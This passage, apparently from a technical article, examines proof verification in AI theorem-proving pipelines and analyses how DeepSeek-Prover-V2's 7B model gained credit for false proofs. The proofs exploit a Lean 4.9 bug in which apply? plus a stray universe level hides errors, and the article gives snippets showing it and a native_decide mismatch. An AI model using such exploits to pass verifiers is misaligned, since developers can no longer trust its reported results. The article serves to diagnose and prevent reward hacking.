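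SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files. Carneiro noticed that a submitter who controls an imported file could therefore hide a false theorem in it. The risk is small if every submission is a single file that may import only Mathlib.

Rob Lewis's autograder, designed to grade homework, also compares a submission with a reference file. When Morrison ran it on a small example of the Lean 4.9 bug, it reported that the theorem was missing. It finds axioms using the same function as `#print axioms`, so it can have the same bugs. SafeVerify also uses this function, but only after the replay, which protects it from a manipulated environment.

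The strictest of these tools is the *Comparator*, from the Lean FRO, a nonprofit organisation that develops Lean. It compares a trusted "challenge" file with an untrusted "solution" file in five steps:

1. Compile both files in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
2. Export their contents to a format that the tool can read without running them.
3. Check that the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both files.
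4. Check that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Run the solution through the kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel written independently.

When the solver has to supply an answer as well as a proof, the comparator can't check whether the answer resolves the question. Suppose a challenge is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It leaves a definition open for the answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step. The comparator accepts this, so a person or another program has to check the answer.

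### What developers have disclosed

The table shows what is known about the checks in the main pipelines. A dash marks missing information, so the pipeline may still have had that check.

| Pipeline | Lean version | Known check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 4.9 | Lean's messages, including warnings |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 4.9 | Probably the same |
| Goedel-Prover | – | Compilation in Lean |
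| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4.9 | REPL, in an environment modelled on V1.5's |
| Kimina-Prover | 4.15 | REPL messages, with separate verdicts for proofs with and without `sorry` |
| Leanabell-Prover | – | Verification in Lean, with compiler warnings allowed |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 4.15 | A check that the team repaired during training |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4.9 | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | Compiler messages |
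| NanoProof | – | REPL, one tactic at a time |

These descriptions cover at most the first two questions. They leave open whether a pipeline also looked for the theorem in the environment, listed its axioms, replayed the proof or compared the statement.

The DeepSeek entries rest mainly on forum comments by Huajian Xin, who co-wrote the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 paper. In a discussion of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Xin linked to the published V1.5 verifier and described it as a very simple method that relied on warning messages. Xin expected V2 to use the same method but had left before the team finished it, so the V2 entry is less certain.

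The setup instructions in Goedel-LM's *Goedel Prover V2 8B* specify the same Lean version as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and the release includes the team's own program for running the REPL. Using the same Lean version makes results easier to compare, but any bug in that version affects both projects. Developers who publish a verifier may still have used different code to compute the reward during training.

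The Kimina team published the server that checked proofs during its prover's reinforcement learning. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs many copies of the official REPL in parallel and returns Lean's messages for each proof. The server's software sorts proofs into those with errors, those valid apart from a `sorry`, and those valid without one.

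When Marco Dos Santos ran one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs through the server, it classified the proof as containing `sorry`. This may be because the server used a newer version of Lean, not because its method was safer than DeepSeek's. The team ran its published tests on Lean 4.15, and users found the missing warning only in Lean 4.12 and earlier.

### Proofs that trust compiled code

Pipelines also have to decide whether to allow `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running a program. This theorem, for example, says that the whole numbers below 100,000 add up to 4,999,950,000:

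```lean
theorem big_sum :
    (List.range 100000).foldl (· + ·) 0 = 4999950000 := by
  native_decide
```

The related tactic `decide` has Lean work through the calculation using its logical rules, which is slow and often fails on a sum this long. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom.

The proof then depends not only on Lean's compiler but also on every place where a programmer has paired a definition with a faster compiled version, because Lean doesn't check that the two agree. A mismatch is easy to create on purpose:

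```lean
def fast (_ : Nat) : Nat := 0

@[implemented_by fast]
def slow (n : Nat) : Nat := n

theorem one_is_zero : slow 1 = 0 := by native_decide
```

By definition, `slow 1` is 1, but the compiled program runs `fast` and gets 0, so Lean accepts a false theorem.

The Lean Language Reference says compiled calculations can generally be trusted inside well-designed tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. But lean4checker and the comparator can't verify these calculations because they have no access to the compiler, so users who want that level of checking have to avoid `bv_decide`.

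A pipeline may therefore accept or reject `native_decide` because of how its check works, even if nobody chose this deliberately. A check that only looks for errors and `sorry` warnings accepts the tactic, while one that permits only the three standard axioms rejects it. SafeVerify rejects even a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

Banning the tactic gives a correct calculation the same reward as a failed proof, and many competition problems in number theory and combinatorics come down to a finite calculation. But allowing it rewards the model for proofs that the kernel hasn't fully checked, including any that exploit a mismatch.

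Some tools let the user choose whether to accept `native_decide`. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a checking service, rejects it by default. Up to Lean 4.28, users allowed it by listing a few shared axioms. Since Lean 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so users have to permit a pattern of axiom names. Axiom Math warns against this for untrusted code, because someone could give a false axiom a matching name.

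### What strict checking costs

Strict checks take longer, and a training run may need millions of them. Dos Santos and colleagues checked 9,419 valid proofs on 64 processor cores in just under eight minutes, or about 3.2 core-seconds per proof. Their server keeps Mathlib in memory between proofs. When they started a fresh REPL for each proof, the time nearly doubled.

Other measurements are higher. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), the Kimina server needed about 10.5 core-seconds per proof on a different machine, with a 60-second limit and a second attempt after each timeout. This is close to Goedel-Prover's ten core-seconds. According to the same paper, Kimina-Prover Preview used 640 cores to check proofs during reinforcement learning.

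The comparator is slower still. In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) asked how fast an early version was. Its developer, Henrik Böving, answered that checking one recent proof took 20 seconds on a single core, including a recheck of Mathlib. He guessed that training would need an answer within about a second. Checking a longer project, with 22 files and 7,384 lines, took 155 seconds in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026).

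Slow proof checking wastes GPU time in reinforcement learning because, as the researcher Jannis Limperg told Rute, the GPUs stand idle while Lean checks each batch. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 8,192 proofs in one training step. An ordinary check of them all would take about 41 seconds on 640 cores, at 3.2 core-seconds per proof. A strict check, at 20 core-seconds per proof, would take more than four minutes if run on every proof, but only those that pass the ordinary check need it. If a quarter pass, the strict check adds about 64 seconds.

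Expert iteration can save more time if it keeps only one proof per theorem, as Goedel-Prover did. A 20-second check of all 28 million proofs from Goedel-Prover's last round would take about 20 hours on the team's 8,000 CPUs, twice as long as the ordinary check. Checking only one proof per solved statement would take less than 40 minutes. If that proof failed, the team could check another accepted proof of the same theorem.

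A faster tool could also check Mathlib once and then trust it, since Mathlib is the same for every proof. Böving described a way to do this in the comparator, by treating Mathlib's theorems as permitted axioms, but he didn't want to add a fast mode to the official tool. He worried that people would no longer know what a positive verdict meant. Another user, Niels Voss, asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

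Axiom Math's service takes this middle course. It compares the statement and checks the axioms, but it relies on the Lean environment in which the proof ran, so code that manipulates Lean itself can still get an invalid proof accepted. *AXLE* (2026), which describes the system behind the service, reports about the same throughput for it as for the Kimina server. This suggests that a pipeline can address more, though not all, of the six questions without losing much speed.

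### Checking during training or only at the end

If developers used a fast check during training and a strict one only for published results, the benchmark scores would be correct, but the model would already have learned from the false proofs that passed the fast check. The released weights would still produce such proofs, and a user with a weaker check might accept them.

GasStationManager, replying to Rute (2025) in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, advised labs to put the safest possible check into the training pipeline. Such a check slows training, but finding a problem later can waste much more computation.

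The main objection, which Chris Bailey raised in Rute's discussion of a better checker, is that replaying everything, including Mathlib, is practical for important final results but not for a training loop. Bailey also doubted that one tool could serve every lab, because labs train in different ways and on different budgets. Rute proposed several levels of checking. The ordinary check would run on every proof, a replay that trusts the stored copy of Mathlib might be fast enough for training, and a full replay would run nightly or weekly. If a stricter level rejected a proof that a weaker one had accepted, the developers would know they had found a bug or an exploit.

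Even a small random sample would reveal many such problems. If one accepted proof in 1,000 is false, a strict check of 3,000 accepted proofs has a 95% chance of finding at least one false proof. At 20 core-seconds per proof, the check takes about 17 core-hours, or a minute and a half on 640 cores. Spot checks can alert developers to an exploit while it is still rare, although the model still earns rewards for the false proofs they miss.

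A pipeline can also check proofs less strictly when it is giving feedback than when it is giving a reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that proves programs correct and uses the Kimina server during its search. Intermediate checks allow unproved goals because they only guide the next attempt. Before the system counts a task as solved, it rechecks the finished proof under rules that forbid bypassing the verifier.

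Strict checks need updating too, because people were still finding and fixing defects in Lean itself in 2026, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* illustrates. Developers who stay on an old version of Lean can save the accepted proofs and recheck them whenever someone reports a new defect.

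## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 come to be credited with false proofs?

The paper that introduced DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 reported that the 7B model, writing proofs without reasoning first, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not solved. Ren and colleagues added these 13 to the large model's 49, for a total of 62 out of 658. They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from Mathlib's theory of cardinal numbers (the sizes of finite and infinite sets), and that the large model did not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they suggested that the technique helped with problems about finite cardinalities.

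The result doesn't fit the rest of the paper. The table shows what each model and mode solved with 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Model and mode | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, without reasoning | 73.2% | 24.7% | 23 problems |
| 7B, with reasoning | 79.9% | 29.6% | 11 problems |
| 671B, without reasoning | 76.7% | 31.2% | 16 problems |
| 671B, with reasoning | 86.6% | 37.1% | 49 problems |

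The 7B model without reasoning comes last on miniF2F and ProofNet but second on PutnamBench, the hardest of the three. Its lead there over the same model with reasoning grew from two problems at 32 attempts to twelve at 1,024, so most of the difference came from something it wrote only rarely.

### Two empty proofs in an appendix

Ren and colleagues printed two of the 7B model's PutnamBench proofs as examples. The first problem, from 2005, concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. With the matrix left out and m standing for ab, the core of the printed proof looks like this:

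```lean
theorem le_any (m n : ℕ) : m ≤ n := by
  calc
    m = Cardinal.toNat m := by simp
    _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp
```

The outer two steps only convert a number to a cardinal and back. The middle step is the whole claim, and the proof leaves it to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with one of its suggestions. The printed argument never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without it. In a matrix of all 1s, the block can be the whole matrix, so ab can be n².

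The second problem, from 2007, is to count the pairs of real polynomials P and Q that satisfy P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1, where P has higher degree than Q. The printed proof restates the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹, in several nested `have` statements, converts the last one into an equation between cardinals, and then calls `apply?`.

On 1 May, a day after Lean users began discussing the paper on Zulip, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. The fault was hard to detect. Auguste Poiroux ran DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs through a REPL-based tool on Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek had used, and reported no problems. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone found a proof in the validation half that contained `apply?`. Poiroux's recheck had missed it because, like DeepSeek's check, it relied on Lean's messages.

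Users then suspected the REPL, a limit of 500 messages in the VS Code editor, and the separate bug in `#print axioms`. Thomas Zhu at first thought the model had not exploited any defect in Lean itself. He withdrew much of that analysis after reproducing the behaviour with Lean's ordinary build command, without the REPL.

### Why Lean 4.9 printed no message

The defect needs only three lines:

```lean
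theorem absurd_claim : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` has no proof, but Lean 4.9 printed neither an error nor a `sorry` warning for this theorem. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) attributes the missing messages to two largely unrelated features of Lean.

One cause was the way Lean handles `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. When `apply?` can't close a goal, it lists partial suggestions and fills the goal with `sorry` so that the user doesn't get an extra error about an unsolved goal. Lean marks a `sorry` as synthetic when the elaborator inserts it to carry on after an error, and hides later errors that mention it because they are usually consequences of the first. In Lean 4.9, `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without logging an error first, so Lean could hide later errors without having reported any.

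The other feature is universe levels, the numbered levels in which Lean arranges types to avoid paradoxes such as a type of all types. `Type _` leaves its level unspecified, and so does `Cardinal.toNat` in the proof above, because Mathlib has separate cardinals for each level. Lean 4.9 raised an error if a proof introduced an unspecified level that did not appear in the theorem's statement.

Together, they produce this sequence:

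1. `apply?` fills the goal with a synthetic `sorry` and logs no error.
2. Lean finds the stray universe level in the proof and raises an error.
3. The error message includes the proof, which contains the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides the message.
4. The error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. Lean therefore never adds it to the environment, and never reaches the step that would have printed the `sorry` warning.

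Both parts are needed. Without the stray universe level, Lean reaches the last step and prints the warning. With an ordinary `sorry` in place of `apply?`, Lean shows the universe error. This explains why the 2005 proof would not compile even with `sorry`, which Monticone had noticed and found puzzling.

It also explains the pointless detour through cardinals. DeepSeek's check rejects a proof that ends in a failed `apply?` unless something else in the proof triggers the universe error. Training on accepted proofs therefore reinforces combining the two, and the model can learn to do so without understanding Lean's error handling. Zhu suggested that the skill the 7B model had discovered was exploiting a bug.

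Lean 4.13 had already removed the problem for theorems. A change to the elaborator moved the universe check later and let Lean continue after an error there, so the `sorry` warning appeared. Nobody in the discussion knew of an earlier report of the bug, so the fix may have been a side effect of other work. Zhu then found a rarer variant, using `partial def` instead of `theorem`, that still produced no messages in the current version. Two days later, Lean's developers had a fix ready for version 4.20.

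### Which checks caught it

The table shows how the defect appeared in different checks on Lean 4.9.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| REPL messages | No error or `sorry` warning |
| VS Code editor | No error or warning |
| `lake build`, set to fail on any warning | Build succeeds |
| lean4checker | No problem found |
| `#print axioms` | "unknown constant" |
| Lewis's autograder | Theorem missing |
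| SafeVerify | Theorem missing |
| Citing the theorem in a later proof | "unknown identifier" |

Only the checks that looked for the theorem by name caught the problem. Rob Lewis and GasStationManager had to adapt their tools to Lean 4.9 after the discovery, so DeepSeek could not simply have downloaded them. But a `#print axioms` line after each proof would have been enough, as Rute noted in a list of recommendations for DeepSeek.

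Rerunning the proofs on a newer version of Lean would also have revealed the `sorry`, but many genuine proofs would have failed too. When the forum user RexWang tried the published miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19, 73 failed, mostly because lemma names had changed since version 4.9.

### An interface bug, not a soundness bug

Rute at first called the defect a soundness bug. Patrick Massot replied that the term refers specifically to a fault that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof. If the kernel accepted a proof of `False`, a user could cite it to prove anything. In this case, the kernel never received the theorem, and no later proof could cite it.

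In Zhu's thread, Kim Morrison called the problem a bad user interface bug because Lean had appeared to accept a proof of `False`. Morrison compared it to redefining the word `theorem` so that it does nothing. Lean would then process a file full of false theorems without reporting an error, but add none of them to the environment. Morrison thought anyone who builds an AI pipeline or a grading tool is responsible for checking that the theorem is in the environment.

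Rute withdrew the term but still argued that Lean should come with a robust, easy-to-use tool, because most people who use Lean never run an external checker. Zhu also wanted `apply?` to leave the goal open when it found no complete proof. Massot was reluctant to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI systems, though Zhu thought the change would help both.

The classification made little difference to DeepSeek's training run, because a theorem that Lean had silently dropped received the same reward as one that the kernel had accepted.

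### How many results were wrong

Lean users identified three false proofs in DeepSeek's published material: the two PutnamBench proofs in the appendix and the miniF2F validation proof. The theorems are true, but the proofs don't prove them. Zhu reproduced the fault with the 2005 Putnam proof. The 2007 proof did not compile as printed, apparently because typesetting had damaged its indentation, but it has the same combination of `apply?` and cardinals.

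The miniF2F results were easy to check because DeepSeek had published the proofs, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. GasStationManager ran them all through SafeVerify, and two failed. One was the `apply?` proof. The other had run out of memory and passed on a larger machine. The test result of 88.9% did not change, and the validation result fell by one problem.

The PutnamBench proofs took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them. InfoQ (2025) reported concerns from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who cited the forum discussion of the PutnamBench proofs and also suspected faulty problem statements. On 6 May, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked the forum for a reliable count, and Rute answered that nobody knew. He expected the final number to be close to 49, because the suspicious technique seemed peculiar to the 7B model.

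On 3 June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, reported that SafeVerify had accepted all 49 proofs submitted for the 671B model. While reading the proofs, Tsoukalas found that two of the 49 formal statements had errors that made the problems much easier than intended. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the count was 47 out of 657. This was still by far the best result on the benchmark, and Lin and colleagues used it when they compared Goedel-Prover-V2 with DeepSeek's model.

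The large model's count therefore fell because of faulty statements, not because of `apply?`. Tsoukalas's check did not include the 13 extra problems credited to the 7B model. If all 13 proofs were false, the 7B model solved at most 10 problems without reasoning, instead of 23. Its non-reasoning mode would then rank last on PutnamBench too, just behind its reasoning mode, which solved 11, and the odd result would disappear.

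DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025. According to GasStationManager's account of the revision, the team acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and repeated that the pattern did not appear in the 671B model's outputs. The team also removed the false miniF2F proof from its published collection. In the paper's breakdown of the validation results, the number of problems solved in one algebra group fell from 18 out of 18 to 17.

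### Where did the model learn it?

Xin told the forum that none of the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proofs Xin had seen used `apply?`. The gap probably existed during that project too, so something new in V2's training led a model to find it.

The April paper attributes these proofs to reinforcement learning, and several forum users assumed the same. GasStationManager remarked that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one. GRPO would also have given an especially large advantage to a false proof that was the only accepted attempt at a hard theorem.

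The 7B model's false proofs came from the mode trained by expert iteration, not the reasoning mode, which was trained by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had taught the model the exploit, it should have shown up at least as strongly in the reasoning mode, but that mode solved only 11 PutnamBench problems. The two modes share weights, so training one can affect the other, but it would be surprising if reinforcement learning had a larger effect on the mode it wasn't training.

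#### False proofs in the expert iteration data

The false miniF2F proof suggests that the exploit was already present during expert iteration. The theorem is that if n nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The attempted derivation uses the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of m nonnegative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. In the proof, the root is a power with exponent `1 / m`, where m is a natural number. Lean rounds such divisions down, so for every m above 1 the exponent is 0 and the power is 1. The intermediate statement is therefore that any two or more nonnegative numbers average at least 1, which is false if they are all 0.

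That step is a false subgoal, so it has no valid proof. Normally, a false subgoal only wastes computation, but the bug allowed a proof that relied on one to be accepted. Before anyone understood the mechanism, Poiroux suggested that `apply?` may have been the model's only way past a subgoal on which it was stuck.

According to the validation results in the April paper, DeepSeek obtained this proof during the curriculum. DeepSeek solved 220 problems in that phase, and the finished 671B model later added two, both AIME problems. The false proof belongs to a group of 18 algebra problems, all solved during the curriculum.

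Ren and colleagues used the accepted proofs from this stage to train both models to write proofs without reasoning. Unless someone removed the false proof, both models trained on it.

A single false proof in the training data would hardly teach the prover to produce others, so this explanation holds only if the data contained many more. That is plausible, because the prover kept retrying the problems it had not yet solved, and false statements would have made up a growing share of these. But DeepSeek has not published the proofs of its other training problems, so nobody outside the company can count the false ones.

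#### The large model as the source

GasStationManager instead inferred from the July revision that the 671B model had written the false proof. The paper describes the breakdown as showing problems solved by the 671B model, and the count in the proof's group fell by one when the proof disappeared from the published collection. If the inference is right, the 671B model could also use the exploit, contrary to the paper's account. The 7B model could then have learned the exploit from the 671B model, because it was trained on outputs that the larger model had produced during reinforcement learning.

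The fall from 18 to 17 confirms that DeepSeek had counted the false proof, but it doesn't show which model wrote it. The note under the same table says that the team collected the validation results throughout the curriculum. GasStationManager may still be partly right, because the paper says only that the best prover available at the time made the attempts in each round, and that prover could have been an early version of the 671B model.

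The finished 671B model almost never used the exploit when it reasoned first. It made 8,192 attempts at each of the 27 miniF2F test problems it failed to solve, or about 221,000 attempts. DeepSeek's check would have counted a working exploit as a solution, so none of these attempts contained one. The same is true of about 614,000 failed attempts at PutnamBench problems, and the 49 proofs that passed were genuine. The large model's reasoning outputs are therefore an unlikely source of the 7B model's use of the exploit, but an earlier version of the large model or its non-reasoning mode could still be the source.

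The exploit was rare even in the 7B model, by the same calculation. Without reasoning, that model made about 500,000 attempts at the 61 miniF2F test problems it failed to solve, and none contained a working exploit. Rute had wondered why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, since the tactic could seemingly solve anything. Leni Aniva, who develops another program for connecting AI models to Lean, guessed that training had stopped before the model learned to use it everywhere.

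#### Records that would settle it

DeepSeek could answer the question from its own training records, if it kept them:

- The accepted proofs from each round of expert iteration, with the model that wrote each one. Rechecking them for missing theorems would show when the exploit first appeared and how often it entered the training data.
- The accepted outputs from both models' reinforcement learning, in order. A rising share of false proofs would show that this stage strengthened the habit.
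- A copy of the 7B model from before reinforcement learning. If it produces the same false proofs of the 13 PutnamBench problems, it learned the exploit earlier.
- The log entry for the false miniF2F proof, which would identify the model and mode that wrote it.

Outsiders can test part of this. The team's fine-tuning data included a public collection of proofs from STP, which they can search for `apply?` and recheck. With enough computing power, they can also run both released models in both modes on Lean 4.9 and count the proofs that produce no warning but don't add the theorem to Lean's environment. This would show which of the finished models produce such proofs, but not which stage of training caused them to.

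## How else did provers gain credit without proving the intended theorem?

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's `apply?` proofs earned credit although they proved nothing. A prover can also earn credit with a valid proof if the formal statement differs from the intended problem. Stricter proof checking doesn't help with this. For example, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a tree search that uses the Kimina server's verdict as its reward, and argues for auditing proofs with Lean's kernel, but the kernel would still accept a valid proof of a badly written statement.

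### How a statement goes wrong

Many faulty statements come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation a value for every input. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a school problem asks which number gives 2 if you subtract 5 and then add 3. The answer is 4, but a translator who declares x as a natural number gets this theorem:

```lean
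theorem find_x (x : ℕ) (h : x - 5 + 3 = 2) : x = 4 := by
  omega
```

Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so x − 5 + 3 is at least 3 and the hypothesis can't hold. The arithmetic tactic `omega` finds the contradiction and closes the goal, and it would also prove x = 100 from the same hypothesis.

If the translator declares x as an integer, `omega` proves x = 4 properly and fails on x = 100. A reader can't tell from the proof of x = 4 whether the prover solved the equation or relied on a contradiction, because the text is the same in both cases.

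The same arithmetic can make a statement false. For integers, 2 − x = x − 4 has the single solution x = 3. For natural numbers, x = 2 also works, because both sides are 0, so nobody can prove that x must be 3.

It can also make a true statement harder to prove. One miniF2F problem asks for the x that satisfies

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53.

On paper, one can clear the denominators. In Lean, the expression still has a value when a denominator is zero, so the proof has to rule out those cases separately. In the forum thread *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), Deming Xu reported failing to get DeepSeek's model to prove this theorem, then finding a proof by splitting it into cases.

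*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that some of miniF2F's formal problems are much easier than the originals because the translator left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or restricted a claim about all real numbers to nonnegative ones. A prover that solves the easier version still gets full credit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes a translation that keeps an inequality but omits the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal.

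It isn't always obvious whether a departure from the original matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also criticise a linear algebra theorem in ProofNet for omitting the condition, which they call essential, that the vector space V has finite dimension. The theorem is that, for a linear map T on V, some subspace shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and has the same image under T as V. This also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the translation is true and more general than the textbook exercise.

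### A miniF2F problem with an impossible hypothesis

The clearest recorded case is `mathd_algebra_275`, in the test half of miniF2F. The original problem states that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The answer is 121/25. The formal version, with a proof, looked like this:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
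    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  norm_num at h
```

The exponent `1 / 4` isn't marked as a real number, so Lean treats it as a division of natural numbers and rounds it down to 0. The base is then 11⁰ = 1, and the hypothesis requires some power of 1 to equal 1/5. `norm_num` simplifies the hypothesis, finds the contradiction and finishes the proof without using the conclusion.

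Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem from this contradiction, using `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`. Kimina-Prover had not solved the problem. The proof counted towards DeepSeek's published score, since Ren and colleagues list as solved all 70 algebra problems that the test half takes from the MATH dataset.

Both teams had used the Kimina team's corrected version of miniF2F. Mert Ünsal, a member of the Kimina team, thought it included every fix from the version maintained by the company Harmonic, and some more. But Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that Harmonic had already fixed this problem. Zhu submitted a correction, and Ünsal accepted it within hours.

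Ren and colleagues had corrected three other miniF2F statements themselves. One declared two variables called n, so the hypothesis n = 3 applied to the wrong one. Another was meant to state that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but a misplaced bracket changed the sum to n² − n + 1. Both statements were false, so no prover could have earned credit for them legitimately.

Developers probably notice false statements more often than vacuous ones. They are likely to check a statement after repeated failures on an easy problem, whereas a proof of a vacuous theorem looks like a success. If teams correct a benchmark mainly by investigating failures, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that raise their scores.

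The errors could still lower scores overall. Rute wrote that the Kimina team's version contained many false and vacuous problems, probably more false than vacuous, so a prover might do better on a corrected version. In the forum's discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, Joseph Myers similarly wrote that some of the unsolved PutnamBench problems were probably false as stated. Myers added that this hardly matters when a prover solves 49 of 657 problems, but matters a great deal when provers solve 80% or 90% of a benchmark.

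### CombiBench and ProverBench

Combinatorics problems often need special definitions, which give a translator more chances to make a mistake. The CombiBench problem `imosl_2011_c6`, from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist, is about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that an early formal version expressed "minimal" by saying that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. A reduced version shows the problem:

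```lean
theorem any_claim (w : ℤ → Bool) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ m < N, ¬ ∀ k : ℤ, w (k + m) = w k) : 2 = 5 := by
  exact (hmin 0 hN (by simp)).elim
```

The proof applies the minimality condition to 0, gets a contradiction, and derives 2 = 5 from it. Adding the condition that m is greater than 0 would fix the statement. DeepSeek's revised paper discusses the same problem.

A single faulty statement matters more on CombiBench than on miniF2F because provers solve so few CombiBench problems. In *CombiBench*'s tests, the best prover solved seven. Ren and colleagues left out problems that didn't work with Lean 4.9 or had several `sorry` placeholders, and their model solved 12 of the remaining 77. One vacuous problem among the 12 would account for a twelfth of the score.

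DeepSeek released another benchmark, ProverBench, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It has 325 problems, 15 from the AIME competition and 310 from textbooks and tutorials. Lean users began finding errors within hours. Niels Voss looked at three number theory problems and found mistakes in all three. The table lists some of the faults reported in Rute's thread.

| Subject of the problem | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
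| A polynomial that alternates between 0 and 1 | The original claim is wrong for P(x) = x, among others | False |
| The remainder of a product after division by a prime | The statement overlooks the prime 2 | False |
| A number that never divides a certain sum | The conclusion is about an unrelated variable | False |
| An indefinite integral | The constant of integration can be any number | False |
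| The derivative of eˣ at x = e | The letter e stands for any real number | Still true |
| A linear map on pairs of integers | The axioms contradict each other | Anything can be proved |

The last fault is the most serious for scoring. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems used Lean's `axiom` command, often incorrectly. The file for the linear map problem introduces a linear map T as a variable and declares T(1, 0) = 3 as an axiom. The axiom then applies to every linear map of that type, including the zero map, so it implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived `False` from it in one line.

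Not all these axioms were contradictory. Zhu noticed that some came from multi-part problems, where the result of part (a) had become an axiom for part (b). The user Sabbir Rahman pointed out that even these results could have been stated as hypotheses instead.

Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" a number of problems using contradictory axioms. The 671B model's best score was 59.1%, or about 192 problems, but DeepSeek had not published the proofs, so users couldn't run `#print axioms` to count how many relied on such axioms. A checker that permits only the three standard axioms would reject these proofs, even though the fault is in the benchmark. It would also reject legitimate proofs of part (b) that cite part (a). It would not flag a proof of `mathd_algebra_275`, where the contradiction is in an ordinary hypothesis.

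DeepSeek-Prover V1's filters for false and vacuous training statements could have caught many of these errors. Rute recommended using the newer, stronger prover to filter ProverBench in the same way, checking edge cases such as n = 0, and writing private proofs of the trickier problems. Zhu suggested turning off the Lean setting that silently declares unknown variables, which would have exposed the unrelated variable in the divisibility problem. Myers described a convention from a collection of formal Olympiad problems. If a hypothesis contains a division, the statement also assumes that the denominator is nonzero, and if the conclusion contains one, the prover has to show that the denominator is nonzero.

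### Is proving a vacuous theorem an exploit?

After finding DeepSeek's proof of `mathd_algebra_275`, Zhu suggested that the model may have learned during reinforcement learning to recognise and exploit errors in formal statements. Arguably, the model also did what it was asked to do, since the theorem follows from its hypotheses and Lean was right to accept the proof. The proof led to a correction of the benchmark.

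If a reward exploit is an output that earns the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, whether this proof is an exploit depends on the purpose of the reward. It is an exploit if the developer wanted a model that can solve problems about exponents, but not if the developer wanted proofs of formal statements. The definition doesn't depend on whether training taught the model to look for contradictions, which a single proof can't show.

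There is good reason to doubt that the model was looking for a contradiction. Simplifying a hypothesis with `norm_num` is a routine first step, so a prover can come across this contradiction by accident. `exfalso` is also common in valid proofs, and in the 1992 Olympiad proof that Ren and colleagues print, the model uses it to dismiss an impossible case. Kimina-Prover, which was also trained by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, didn't find the one-line proof.

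DeepSeek's recipe gave its models practice in using faulty statements. Xin and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-Prover V1 partly on disproofs of mistranslated statements, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's subgoal curriculum could produce vacuous theorems. The model could have learned to use such statements from either source during expert iteration, without reinforcement learning.

Several experiments could show whether reinforcement learning made a difference:

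- Give the model correct and vacuous versions of the same problems, before and after reinforcement learning. If success on the vacuous versions rises much more than on other problems that were equally hard for the model at the start, training has strengthened this skill in particular.
- Look at failed attempts on sound problems. A model with a habit of looking for contradictions would often try to derive `False` from consistent hypotheses, and would do so more often after training.
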